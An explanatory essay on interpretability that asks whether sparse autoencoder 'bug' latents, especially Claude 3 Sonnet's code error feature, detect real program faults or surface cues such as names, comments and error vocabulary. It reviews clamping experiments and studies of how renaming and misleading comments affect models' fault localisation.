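# Do "bug detector" latents respond to faults in code or to surface cues?

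## What is a bug latent, and what would count as detecting a bug?

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard for people to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of that dictionary is a latent, which many papers call a "feature". Some latents are active mainly on a subject people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or neuroscience. A bug latent is one that somebody has labelled as responding to bugs, errors or vulnerabilities in code, whether or not the label is right.

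The best-known bug latent is the "code error feature" of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Others have followed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, also used sparse autoencoders to look for how models represent whether a program is valid. It is an open question whether any of these latents respond to the defect in a program or to things that often accompany defects, such as a "FIXME" comment or an error message.

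### How a latent gets its label

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the idea of treating this running total as a residual stream. By the middle layers, the vector at a token carries information about that token and the text before it, but not the text after it, because these models process text from left to right.

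Call the residual-stream vector at one token **x**, with *D* entries. An SAE with *F* latents does the following, in the version that Templeton and colleagues used:

$$z_i = \max\left(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i\right)$$

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{d}_0 + z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

$$L = \text{average of}\;\; |\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda\left(z_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + z_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + z_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\right)$$

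The top line is the encoder. For latent *i*, it measures how far **x** points along a learned direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, adds a learned offset $c_i$, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The result, $z_i$, is the latent's activation, and the latent "fires" when $z_i$ is above zero. The middle line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation **r** of the original vector by adding each active latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, scaled by its activation, to a constant vector $\mathbf{d}_0$. Training minimises the loss $L$, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, averaged over many tokens. Here λ sets the weight of the penalty, and vertical bars denote the length of a vector. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to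 compensate, without making the reconstruction worse.

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers. An SAE can have many more latents than **x** has entries, but only a few can be active at once (*Position*, 2025). Some SAEs get this sparsity from the activation function rather than from a penalty (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, which is about 0.03% of the smallest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore unexplained, and a model may well hold information for which no latent exists.

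The training loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and labels such as "bug" are added afterwards. Openly available dictionaries are too large to label by hand. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses 425,984 latents across the 26 layers of one small model. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A program collects passages on which the latent fires, usually including those in a corpus that activate it most strongly, a choice that can mislead. One language model describes what the passages share, and another tries to predict from that description where the latent will fire in new text. The label is therefore a guess about what the passages have in common, and passages that contain bugs tend to have several things in common.

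### Specificity and sensitivity

Two numbers describe how well a label fits. Specificity is the share of a latent's activations on which the labelled concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of cases of the concept on which the latent fires. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 functions, of which 50 are faulty, and a bug latent fires on 40 functions, of which 30 are faulty. Its specificity is 30/40, or 75%, and its sensitivity is 30/50, or 60%. (Statisticians use "specificity" for something else, the share of sound functions on which the latent stays silent, here 940/950. What the literature on latents calls specificity, they call precision.)

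Now suppose the latent fired on exactly the 40 functions that contain a "FIXME" comment. A latent that responds only to the word "FIXME" would produce the same 75% and 60%. As long as faults and these comments appear together in the test collection, we can't tell from either number which of them the latent responds to.

Sensitivity is also harder to measure. Templeton and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generating text about a concept in an unbiased way. Tian and colleagues worked around this by giving a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, asking for ten new passages of the same kind, and counting how many of the new ones activated the latent. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 with a high interpretability score, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A latent can therefore be easy to interpret and still miss many examples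 of what its label describes.

The method measures coverage of texts that resemble the known examples, so a bug latent whose examples are all divisions by zero could score 100% and still miss every other kind of bug. The procedure also kept only latents that still fired on at least 90% of their examples after each example was cut to ten tokens either side of the activating token. It would probably have excluded a latent that compared a line of code with a comment fifty tokens earlier.

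### Kinds of fault

A fault is a defect that can make a program do something its author didn't intend. The IEEE standard that *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) cites distinguishes a fault, which is an incorrect step, process or data definition in the program, from a failure, which is the wrong output that someone observes. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if no one supplies the input that triggers it.

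A syntax error is a fault that breaks the grammar of the programming language. Python cannot run `while True print('Hello world')`, for example, because a colon is missing. The error message can mark a different place from the fault. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* points out that the message here marks the word `print`, while the missing colon belongs just before it. A runtime error stops grammatical code while it is running. The expression `4 + spam*3` stops with a NameError if `spam` is undefined, and `'2' + 2` stops with a TypeError because Python cannot add a number to text.

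A logic fault gives no such sign. The program runs to the end but returns a wrong answer. TU Delft (2024) warns its students that such errors are generally the hardest to discover because they can be invisible to the developer. Security faults can be even harder to notice. A program that inserts user input directly into a database query returns correct results for honest users, but anyone who types query code instead of a name can gain access to the database.

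Faults and error messages can therefore each occur without the other. Logic and security faults usually produce no message, and sound programs often produce one. For example, the Python documentation includes a loop that prompts for a number until it gets a valid one, handling the ValueError that invalid input raises, and a line, `raise NameError('HiThere')`, written only to cause an error.

### A fault needs an intention

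The line `return left - right` is wrong in a function called `add` but correct in one called `subtract`, so the line alone doesn't determine whether it is a bug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner as saying that a specification is whatever has "correctness jurisdiction" over a program. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) criticizes the usual phrases for leaving out the specification, as if a program on its own could be correct or faulty.

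Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, define a fault relative to a specification *R*. A part of a program is a fault if some replacement for it would make the program correct on at least one more input, while keeping it correct on every input where it already was. In the `add` case, `left - right` equals `left + right` only when `right` is zero. Replacing the minus with a plus makes the program correct for all pairs of numbers, so the minus is a fault. If *R* instead specifies a difference, the program is already correct for every pair, so the same line has no fault.

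Their own example also shows that a fault may not have a single location. A loop adds up the entries a[0] to a[N−1] of a list, but under the specification it should add a[1] to a[N], so the program is right only when a[0] equals a[N]. One repair starts and ends the loop one step later. Another leaves the loop alone and adds `a[i+1]` at each step in place of `a[i]`. Either repair works, so the fault has two possible locations, but making both repairs leaves the program wrong again. The starting value `i=0` is not a fault on its own, since no change to it alone improves the program. A latent has an activation at every token, but a fault like this one has no single buggy token, so the fair test is whether the latent fires somewhere in the function when the mismatch is present.

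In practice an author's intention reaches the model as text: the names of functions, the description at the head of a function (its docstring), comments and tests. This upsets the neat division between the surface of a program and its meaning. A surface cue, in the sense used from here on, is a feature of the text that often accompanies faults but can come or go without changing what the program does. A "FIXME" comment fits the description. So does a misspelling, in this sound function:

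```
def mean(values):
    totl = sum(values)
    return totl / len(values)
```

Correcting the spelling in only the last line makes the program stop with a NameError, because nothing has defined `total`, so the better-spelt version is the faulty one. A function's name also meets the definition of a surface cue, because renaming `add` to `subtract` throughout a program doesn't change what the computer does. But the renaming does change whether `return left - right` is a mistake. Names and docstrings are partly surface and partly specification, so an experimenter who edits them to remove a cue may also remove or create a fault.

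A latent that detects faults in general has to respond to the relation between code and intention. It should fire on `return left - right` in a function named `add` but not in one named `subtract`, and the reverse for `return left + right`. Neither the name nor the operator alone gives any information about whether the function is faulty. The vector at a token contains nothing from later text, so a test written below the function can affect the latent only from the test onwards, even if the test plainly shows that the function is wrong.

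### Five rival readings

Suppose, then, that a latent fires on many passages with bugs in them. At least five accounts would explain that.

(a) The token reading: the latent fires on particular tokens, such as "error" or "FIXME", wherever they occur.

(b) On the surprise reading, the latent fires on any token to which the model gave a low probability. Such a latent would do better than chance on real bugs. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) examined 8,296 bug-fixing changes in ten Java projects and found that buggy lines were less predictable than other lines, and that the fixes made them more predictable. Although the study's language model did little more than count short sequences of tokens, inspecting the least predictable lines first was about as efficient as using two established bug finders, PMD and FindBugs. *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) applied the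 same idea with a pre-trained neural model.

(c) On the setting reading, the latent fires in settings where errors are common, such as bug reports and interactive sessions, in which a programmer types commands one at a time and sees each result.

(d) On the one-class reading, the latent detects a single class of fault, such as the use of undefined names. Templeton and colleagues suspected that many latents represent different kinds of error. Such a latent would detect real faults, and the only error would be that the label "bug" is too broad.

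(e) The general reading: it detects faults of all kinds.

The inputs below separate them. The token reading here concerns the words "error" and "FIXME", and the one-class reading concerns undefined names.

| Input | Token | Surprise | Setting | One class | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `error = predicted - actual` in a sound statistics script | fires | silent | silent | silent | silent |
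| A sound loop whose counter has the name `zebra` | silent | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| An interactive session in which every line is right | silent | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| An interactive session in which `add` returns a difference, under a "FIXME" comment | fires | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| A standard loop over a[0] to a[N−1], below a comment that asks for a[1] to a[N] | silent | silent | silent | silent | fires |

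A real latent may not fit any one column. It could respond to surprise, but only in code. Activations vary in strength, so a latent could also respond to undefined names more strongly in an interactive session than in a file. The last row depends on the model too. Its surprise entry is "silent" because the loop is so ordinary, but a capable model whose predictions take account of the comment may give the opening `0` a low probability. An experimenter can check this in the model's next-token probabilities. The better the model, the more often code that contradicts a stated intention will also be surprising, and the more the choice between the surprise reading and the general reading will depend on inputs like the `zebra` loop, where the code is odd but correct.

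## What does the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to?

The code error feature is latent 1M/1013764, one of about a million in the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for latents that fire on code because one can say precisely what is correct in a program. They measured this latent's activation on short programs. They also clamped it, forcing it to a chosen value while the model ran, to see how the output changed. From the activations, they concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

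The feature's label varies somewhat. Later in the same paper, the latent is described as activating on "bugs and exceptions", and Anthropic's public summary mentions features that respond to "bugs in computer code". An exception is the signal Python raises when it cannot carry out an instruction, and bugs and exceptions can each occur without the other. The team's test inputs support some of these labels better than others.

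### The misspelt variable

The first input is an interactive Python session in which someone defines a function and calls it:

```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

`rihgt` is undefined, so calling the function raises a NameError. The latent fires almost continuously once the model reaches the misspelling. The session contains neither "error" nor "FIXME", and no error message has appeared yet, which rules out the explanation that the latent responds to such tokens. The latent even fires before Python reports the error, since Python accepts the definition and raises the NameError only when someone calls the function.

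This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team may have used this input to find the latent. Their main search method was to give the model a prompt about a concept and see which latents were most active on it. Many latents are active on every token, so some latent was bound to fire on `rihgt`. If the team picked this latent because it fired there, only the later inputs tested it.

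The next two inputs contain the same misspelling in C and in Scheme, a language that writes the sum as `(+ left rihgt)`. The latent fires in both, even though these languages look very different from Python, so it doesn't depend on Python's punctuation or keywords. By contrast, latents for basic elements of code fired in Python and related languages such as Java but not in distant ones such as Haskell. The code error feature was the only concrete example the team had found of a code latent that fires across many languages.

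But this doesn't rule out any of the five readings, because each could hold in three languages as easily as in one. All three inputs are also terminal sessions (the C one displays a file and then compiles it), which fits the setting reading. The timing counts against that reading, because a latent that responded only to the setting should also fire before the misspelling. The obvious comparison is the same session with `right` spelt correctly, but Templeton and colleagues do not report activations for that version.

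"Scaling Monosemanticity" tests the misspelling in English prose. A user asks an assistant to simplify some walking directions, one of which is to "turn rihgt", and the latent does not activate. The misspelling is improbable in directions too, so this result rules out a latent that responds to improbable tokens in any text, as well as a general detector of misspellings. The latent could still be one that responds to improbable tokens only in code.

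Unlike the code, the prose input is in English, is formatted as a chat, and contains a harmless misspelling, since readers will still understand "turn rihgt" as "turn right". A fault detector should be inactive on this input, but so should any latent that is active only on code. The chat format also adds a small doubt, because the dictionary's training text contained no chats in this format.

### Errors without a misspelling

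To test whether the latent only detected typos in code, the team tried `1 / 0` in a Python session, and the latent fired. That line contains no misspelling or undefined name, so the latent doesn't respond only to typos or only to undefined names.

However, `1 / 0` is one of the most familiar errors in programming, and tutorials often use it to show what an exception looks like. A latent could have learned a division sign followed by a zero as one of several stock patterns. An expression such as `1 / (3 - 3)` would have been a harder test, because the model would have to work out that the divisor is zero.

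The next input is a function that prints a message a given number of times:

```
>>> def repeat(message, n):
...     for _ in range(n):
...         print(message)
...
>>> repeat("hello", -1)
```

The latent fires here too. Templeton and colleagues describe the call as invalid input, but Python runs it without an error. `range(-1)` is an empty sequence, so the loop runs zero times and the call prints nothing. Whether that is a mistake depends on what `repeat` was meant to do, and there is no docstring, so calling it an error is the researchers' interpretation. Printing nothing seems reasonable when asked for minus one copies.

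If the latent fired only when an exception was coming, it should not have fired on this call, unless the model wrongly expected one. The model's own continuation of the session would show what it expected, but the paper doesn't include it. A latent for code that its author probably didn't intend would fire on this call. So would a latent for improbable tokens in code, since people seldom ask for a negative number of repetitions. All of these hand-written inputs are therefore consistent with the latent responding to surprising tokens in code.

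### The examples from the dataset

The team also looked through passages from two public text collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, on which the latent fires. They list seven kinds of case:

- writing past the end of an array
- asserting something provably false, such as `1==2`
- passing a string to a function that needs an integer
- dividing by zero
- adding a string to an integer
- writing to a null pointer, an address that refers to no usable memory
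- exiting with a nonzero code, which by convention reports a failure to whatever started the program

This range is the best evidence against the one-class reading, because an array overflow and a type error have little in common as text. But the list doesn't include a function that runs to the end and returns the wrong answer. Every item is an operation that goes wrong at a definite point, a claim that is obviously false, or a report of failure.

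Templeton and colleagues also print eight of the strongest examples, six of which contain a word that signals a problem. One defines a function called `thisFunctionCrashes`, which calls `undefinedVariable`. Another calls a method named `hahahaICrash`. A third tries to import `notAValidPythonModule`, and a fourth connects to a host at badssl.com, a site for testing how software handles bad security certificates. A fifth divides by zero beside a file name that begins with `macro-error`, and a sixth writes to a null pointer after the marker `[[unsafe]]`. The other two are a script that ends in `exit 1` and a loop that reads `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1`.

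In most of these examples, the programmer evidently wanted the failure. A function named `thisFunctionCrashes` that crashes does what it was meant to do, so it has no fault in the sense defined earlier. A loop that repeats until zero equals one is a deliberate infinite loop, and a script that detects a problem and exits with code 1 is working properly. The printed examples therefore fit the label "errors" better than the label "bugs". They are also consistent with a weaker form of the token reading. The latent doesn't need a word like "crash", since it fires on `1 / 0`, but such words may still raise its activation.

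The team cautions that they had not established that the latent represents all forms of error in code, so its sensitivity is uncertain. Its specificity is also unmeasured. The team used Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four other latents, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match with the label. The paper gives no such ratings for the code error feature, and *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that it fires on many things that are not code errors.

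### The missing inputs

Four candidates remain after these tests. The latent may respond to a collection of stock cues (misspelt names, a division by zero, the text of error messages). It may respond to improbable tokens in code, or to anything that makes the model expect an error message. Or it may respond to faults in general. Small changes to the `add` session would separate them:

| Version of the `add` session | Stock cues | Improbable tokens in code | Expected error message | Faults in general |
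| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `rihgt` both as the parameter and in the sum, so the code is correct | fires | fires at the first `rihgt` | silent | silent |
| `left + count`, where nothing defines `count` | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| `left - right` | silent | fires if the model expected a plus | silent | fires |
| `left + right`, below the error message of an earlier, unrelated command | fires | silent | silent | silent |

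Templeton and colleagues report none of the four checks. The consistent misspelling is the most direct check on the `rihgt` result, because it keeps the odd word and removes the fault. If the latent still fired at full strength, misspelling would explain much of the original response. The undefined `count` tests whether the latent fires on a fault with no odd spelling.

The wrong operator matters most for the label "bug". Python runs `left - right` without an error, both variables exist, and every token is ordinary. The only fault is that the function subtracts when its name implies a sum. A latent that fired on everything the team tried but not on this would be detecting code that fails visibly, which is useful but narrower than the label.

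The last row concerns the setting as well as stock cues, because an earlier error message shows that things have already gone wrong in the session. A crossed test, with all four combinations of fault and cue, would test these possibilities systematically. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers can't run these inputs through the model and measure the latent's activation.

### The addition latent

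The same paper contains a much better controlled case, latent 1M/697189, which fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on `bar` when the function returns `x + y`, but not when it returns `x * y`. The two versions differ by one character, so the function's name, arguments and layout can't explain the difference. The latent also fires at the end of any function definition that implements addition.

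A latent that simply looked for a plus sign nearby would pass this test, and the team's next test deals with that. They defined `foo` as addition and `goo` as multiplication, and then defined `bar` as a call to one or the other. The latent fires on `bar` when `bar` calls `foo`, and not when it calls `goo`. Both versions of the program contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and they differ only in which function `bar` calls. To respond correctly, the model has to carry the meaning of `foo` from its definition to the place where `bar` uses it. (Swapping the definitions, so that `goo` adds and `foo` multiplies, would also exclude a response to the name `foo`.)

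The code error feature, 1M/1013764, has not been tested on programs as closely matched as the two `bar` programs, which are nearly identical. Its positive and negative cases differ in many tokens at once, as the English directions and the Python session do. The evidence that 1M/1013764 tracks whether a program is wrong is therefore weaker than the evidence that 1M/697189 tracks what a program does, even though the code error label is better known.

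The addition latent also suggests that the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet represents what a function computes, at least for addition, and a fault detector could use that information. It doesn't show whether any latent compares what a function computes with what its name implies.

### What the team changed when they clamped the latent

Activations show when a latent fires but not whether the model makes any use of it. For that, Templeton and colleagues turned to clamping. They split the activation vector **x** at each token into the dictionary's reconstruction **r** and the leftover error. They set one latent in the reconstruction to a chosen value *v*, put the leftover error back unchanged, and let the later layers run on the result. In the notation used earlier, where $z_i$ is the latent's own activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction, the new vector is

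$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The rest of **x** is unchanged, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The team applied this change at every token, so in the `add` session it also affects the opening lines and the correct parts of the code.

They chose *v* as a multiple of the largest activation the latent had reached on the dictionary's training data. Interesting results typically required values outside the range the latent reaches by itself. They suspected this was because they changed one latent at a time, while in normal text several related latents would be active together. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically repeated a single token.

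For the code error feature they report three results, all from Python sessions with the `add` function:

When the code is correct and the latent is set to 3 times its maximum activation, the model answers `add(1, 2)` with an invented traceback (the report Python prints when an error stops a program) that ends in a TypeError.

The model correctly predicts a NameError when the code contains the misspelt name `rihgt`. Clamping the latent to −5 times its maximum makes the model output 3 instead, which is what the program would have returned without the misspelling.

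(3) The prompt is the misspelt code with an extra `>>>` at the end, which signals that a new line of code is coming. With the latent again set to −5 times its maximum, the model rewrites the function with `right` spelt correctly.

### Fault or error output?

There are two ways to explain this. On the fault explanation, the latent represents that the code is faulty, and later layers use that information to predict what comes next. On the output explanation, the latent's direction makes error messages more or less likely without relying on the model's assessment of the code.

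Both explanations fit the invented traceback, but its details slightly favor the output explanation. The error message is that Python can't add an integer to an integer, which is false, and the traceback cites line 3 of a file called `add.py`, though the function was typed into an interactive session. The file path also included a real person's name, which the team removed before publication. These details look more like a typical traceback from the training data than a diagnosis of this function. I wouldn't put much weight on them, however, since any traceback for correct code has to get something wrong.

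The output explanation also covers the second result, in which the model gives 3, the answer of the repaired program. Once error messages are suppressed, 3 is the natural output after `add(1, 2)`, because the function's name and arguments are enough to suggest it, whatever the body contains. A function called `f`, with a misspelt variable in a less guessable formula, would be a fairer test, because the model could then reach the right number only by working through the intended calculation.

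The rewritten function is the hardest result to account for with the output explanation, because making tracebacks less likely wouldn't, by itself, lead the model to fix the code. The extra `>>>` is a prompt for code, so there is no error message to suppress and no obvious answer to print in its place. The model could have typed any command, but it rewrote the faulty function without the fault.

The result doesn't clearly support the fault explanation either. If the negative clamp had removed the information that `add` was faulty, the model would have had no reason to define it again. The direction may instead affect the code the model writes, with a negative value favouring correct tokens over faulty ones. Or the model may have merely repeated the earlier definition, as language models often do, while the clamp made the improbable spelling `rihgt` less likely than `right`. This second explanation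 requires only a latent for improbable tokens in code. To choose between the two, it would help to know how often the unclamped model rewrites the function from the same prompt, and whether the clamped model also repairs a wrong operator.

Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat delicate" because the rewriting depends on the details of the prompt, but they still see the fact that it occurs at all as a sign of "a deep connection" between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs. That seems like a fair reason to investigate further. A single output that depends on the exact prompt can show that an effect is possible, but not how general it is.

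### What clamping can show about cue against fault

Setting a latent to −5 times its maximum is also different from switching it off. The encoder never produces a negative activation, so switching the latent off means setting *v* to zero, which changes only the tokens where it was active. Setting it to −5 times its maximum pushes strongly in the opposite direction at every token, including those where the latent was inactive.

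In the discussion below *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter worried that weak activations of other latents might jointly represent code errors, but added that Anthropic had shown evidence against this by ablating the code error feature and getting output without an error. However, ablating a latent means setting it to zero, and the team pushed this one well below zero. A change that large could outweigh other latents that still carried information about the error. The result shows that this direction can override the model's prediction of a NameError, but not that the prediction normally depends on this latent alone.

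The paper's appendix compares clamping the latent with adding simpler steering vectors. The team built each vector by averaging the model's activations on one or two examples of a concept and subtracting the average on contrasting examples. For code errors, clamping the latent usefully changed the output, but adding such a vector didn't. So the latent's direction works better for steering than a crude difference between activations on faulty and sound prompts, though the team noted that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

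Neither finding shows whether the latent responds to faults or to surface cues. In an SAE, a latent's activation normally depends on its encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, but clamping replaces that activation with a value the experimenter chooses. The effect of clamping then depends on the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, so it gives no information about which inputs activate the latent.

A latent that responded only to telling names such as `thisFunctionCrashes` would give the same steering results as one that responded to genuine faults. Code with such names often comes before an error message, so a model trained to predict text would predict better if it raised the probability of a traceback after them. Forcing either latent up would then produce an invented traceback, and forcing it down would suppress a real one. Templeton and colleagues list as a potential shortcoming of their method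 that a latent's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, though they had seen no evidence of this. Even perfect agreement between the two would not show whether this latent responds to faults or to names.

Clamping can be more informative when the model writes new code, because the experimenter can then check whether the output contains a real fault. The team did this with another latent, 1M/570621, which they labelled "unsafe code". When they clamped it to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that left out a `+ 1` and so reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, which overflowed the space when copied into it. The program also never released the memory. Nothing in the code was labelled as a problem. When they clamped a latent for backdoors, however, the model wrote a backdoor with helpful comments and variable names such as `socket_backdoor`, so the output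 contained both a fault and surface cues to it. The team reports no experiment in which a positive clamp on the code error feature led the model to write faulty code.

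## Which surface cues accompany bugs, and why might a latent learn them?

Six of the eight strongest printed examples of the code error feature contain a word that signals a problem, but words are only one kind of surface cue. In each row below, the cue appears in code that does what its author intended.

| Cue | Example in sound code | Why it often accompanies faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment | `return abs(x)  # FIXME: wrong for negatives` | Programmers mark code that they know is broken |
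| Error vocabulary | `assertRaises(ZeroDivisionError, mean, [])` | People paste error messages beside the code that caused them |
| Identifier | `bad_rows = [r for r in rows if r < 0]` | Teaching examples often name faulty code `bad` or `unsafe`, and a misspelt name is often undefined |
| Formatting and style | `if(x<0) :x=-x` | A programmer in a hurry may write untidy code and also make mistakes |
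| Length | `total = a + b`, then `result = total`, then `return result` | A longer function has more places for a mistake |
| Setting | `- return a + b` above `+ return b + a` | People post code that doesn't work, and record their repairs |

The last example is a diff, which records a change to code by marking each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. When the change fixes a bug, the line with the minus sign is usually the faulty one. Here both lines give the same sum.

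In the first row, somebody fixed the function but left the old note in place. The usual markers also mean different things. FIXME normally marks a known fault, TODO unfinished work, and HACK an ugly solution that works. A latent that fired on all three would therefore fire on a lot of sound code.

Because the model processes text from left to right, a cue can affect a latent's activity only from the cue's position onwards. A function name, a comment above the code or a question such as "Why does this return None?" comes before the fault, so a latent that responds to it may already be active at the faulty line. A traceback comes afterwards and can't explain activity at that line. A misspelt name such as `rihgt` is a harder case because the cue and the fault can be the same token.

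Style is the least certain entry in the table. *VulStyle* (Biringa, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) argues that irregular naming and unusual expressions can indicate risky programming habits. Its detector, which takes style features as an extra input, beat other transformer models on two collections of vulnerable code by 4–48% in F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged). That figure compares whole models, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of style. The style features also mostly record which constructs a function uses, such as `try` statements and pointer types, rather than its layout. Replacing a pointer changes the program, so much of what the paper calls style isn't a surface cue in the sense used here.

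### Datasets that print their own labels

The Juliet test suite is a public collection of small programs with known flaws, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distributes for testing bug-finding tools. In outline, a flawed function in it looks like this:

```
void CWE369_Divide_by_Zero__int_01_bad()
{
    int data;
    /* POTENTIAL FLAW: Set data to zero */
    data = 0;
    printIntLine(100 / data);
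}
```

Each flawed function's name gives the flaw's number in a standard list of software weaknesses and ends in `bad`. Corrected versions have `good` in their names, and a comment beginning with "FIX" marks the repair. A latent that fired only on `bad` in a function's name could reach 100% specificity and sensitivity on these functions without any information about division.

Renaming the functions doesn't remove all the surface cues, because the "POTENTIAL FLAW" comments remain. These comments are less reliable cues than the function names, since some corrected versions keep the risky line and its comment but give that line a harmless value. A latent that responded to the comments would therefore look like an imperfect bug detector, and the imperfection would arguably make it more convincing.

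*LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) planted vulnerabilities in software that moves assets between blockchains, and asked language models to diagnose them with and without the original comments. The executable code was the same both times. gpt-oss-120b did best without comments, with 218 correct diagnoses in 400 runs across four attacks. With comments, it made 306. The gains came mainly from attacks where the comments gave clues to the planted flaw. With comments, the results were nearly perfect on one attack but no better on another.

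A diagnosis counted as correct only if the model identified the planted vulnerability. But a correct diagnosis can still come from a surface cue. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* points out that a model may name a missing check because a comment describes it.

### How models' answers shift when only the cue changes

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale. They started with 1,307 Python and Java programs, each with a written description of what it should do. They planted a fault in one line, such as a loop that runs one step too far or a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked ten language models which line was wrong. When a model found the fault, they edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again. The edits were misleading comments and variable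 names, code that never runs and, in Java, reordered functions.

After these edits, the models failed to find the same fault in 78% of cases. Names partly specify what a program is supposed to do, but every prompt repeated the written description, so the new names didn't change the intended behavior.

But the 78% probably overstates the effect of the edits. Most of the models found fewer than half of the planted faults beforehand, and a model that finds a fault once may miss it in a second run on the same program. The procedure that Haroon and colleagues describe doesn't include rerunning the models on the unedited programs, so this inconsistency may account for part of the loss.

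Applying an edit repeatedly gives better evidence. In Python, accuracy on the faults a model had already found was 42.88% after one application and 29.34% after eight. In Java it fell from 15.82% to 8.57%. Querying the model again can't explain why accuracy keeps falling as the edits accumulate. Length might explain some of the decline, since comments and dead code make a program longer. Accuracy was highest with misleading names, which add little text, at 29.02%, compared with 25.63% with misleading comments and 20.38% with dead code.

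Haroon and colleagues' example with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less convincing. The model found an off-by-one fault in a program that places queens on a chessboard. After they changed two names and added a misleading comment, the model chose the line `result.append(list())` instead. They count this as an error, but as printed, that line stores an empty list where one would expect an arrangement of queens, so the model may have found another fault.

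Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, found a much smaller effect. They fine-tuned five models of 7–8 billion parameters to classify C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe, then tested them on functions altered with seven edits from earlier work by Ullah and colleagues, including random names, random comments, extra spaces and line breaks, and unreachable code. F1 fell by 3.86 to 7.21 percentage points. For models trained to write out their reasoning before the verdict, the drop was mostly within 1.12 points.

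The two studies use different measures. Haroon and colleagues track only answers that were initially right, so an edit can only lower the score. In F1, the verdicts an edit corrects offset those it spoils. Random names are also less disruptive than misleading ones, because they remove a clue without adding a false one.

The reasoning models' stability is also less impressive than it sounds, because their accuracy on a test set of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions was only 52–54% before any edits and had little room to fall.

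Huang and colleagues also found a cue that is not in the table above, the kind of function in which vulnerabilities tend to occur. They trained models, without written reasoning, to separate vulnerable functions from unrelated sound ones. On new functions, the models wrongly flagged 22–30% of the unrelated sound ones, but 94–95% of repaired versions of vulnerable ones. The models had apparently learned which functions resemble vulnerable ones without learning to recognise the flaw. This isn't a surface cue as defined earlier, because an experimenter can't change what a function is for without changing what it does. Removing comments and renaming variables would therefore leave the cue in place, and only comparing faulty functions with their repaired versions would expose it.

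A model that does worse after random renaming may have lost a useful name, or it may handle odd names badly. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by giving one program the names from another, unrelated program. The models' answers often moved towards the meaning of the borrowed names, whereas confusion alone should make answers worse in no particular direction. The tasks were general ones, such as summarising code and matching it to a description, and the models included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. Names mattered less in a control task that asked for a variable's type, which the model could work out from nearby code.

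Newer models can still have this sensitivity. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on what short programs do when they run. GPT-5.2 scored 99.24% on the original programs but about 76% after the variables were renamed. Gemini-3-Pro did equally well on the original programs, and its score changed less after the renaming. The task doesn't involve finding bugs, but a model that misjudges what a program does will also misjudge whether it is faulty.

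In vulnerability detection, *SoK* (2025) found that renaming worked as an attack on every model tested. A model's accuracy on unedited code also poorly predicted how well it withstood such attacks.

### From a model's answer to a single latent

These studies all measured models' answers rather than individual latents, and an answer depends on many latents across many layers. A model could contain a latent that fires on every fault and still answer incorrectly because a misleading comment has more influence on later layers. A latent that fires only on "FIXME" could also exist in a model that answers correctly after every edit, because other latents carry the information about the fault.

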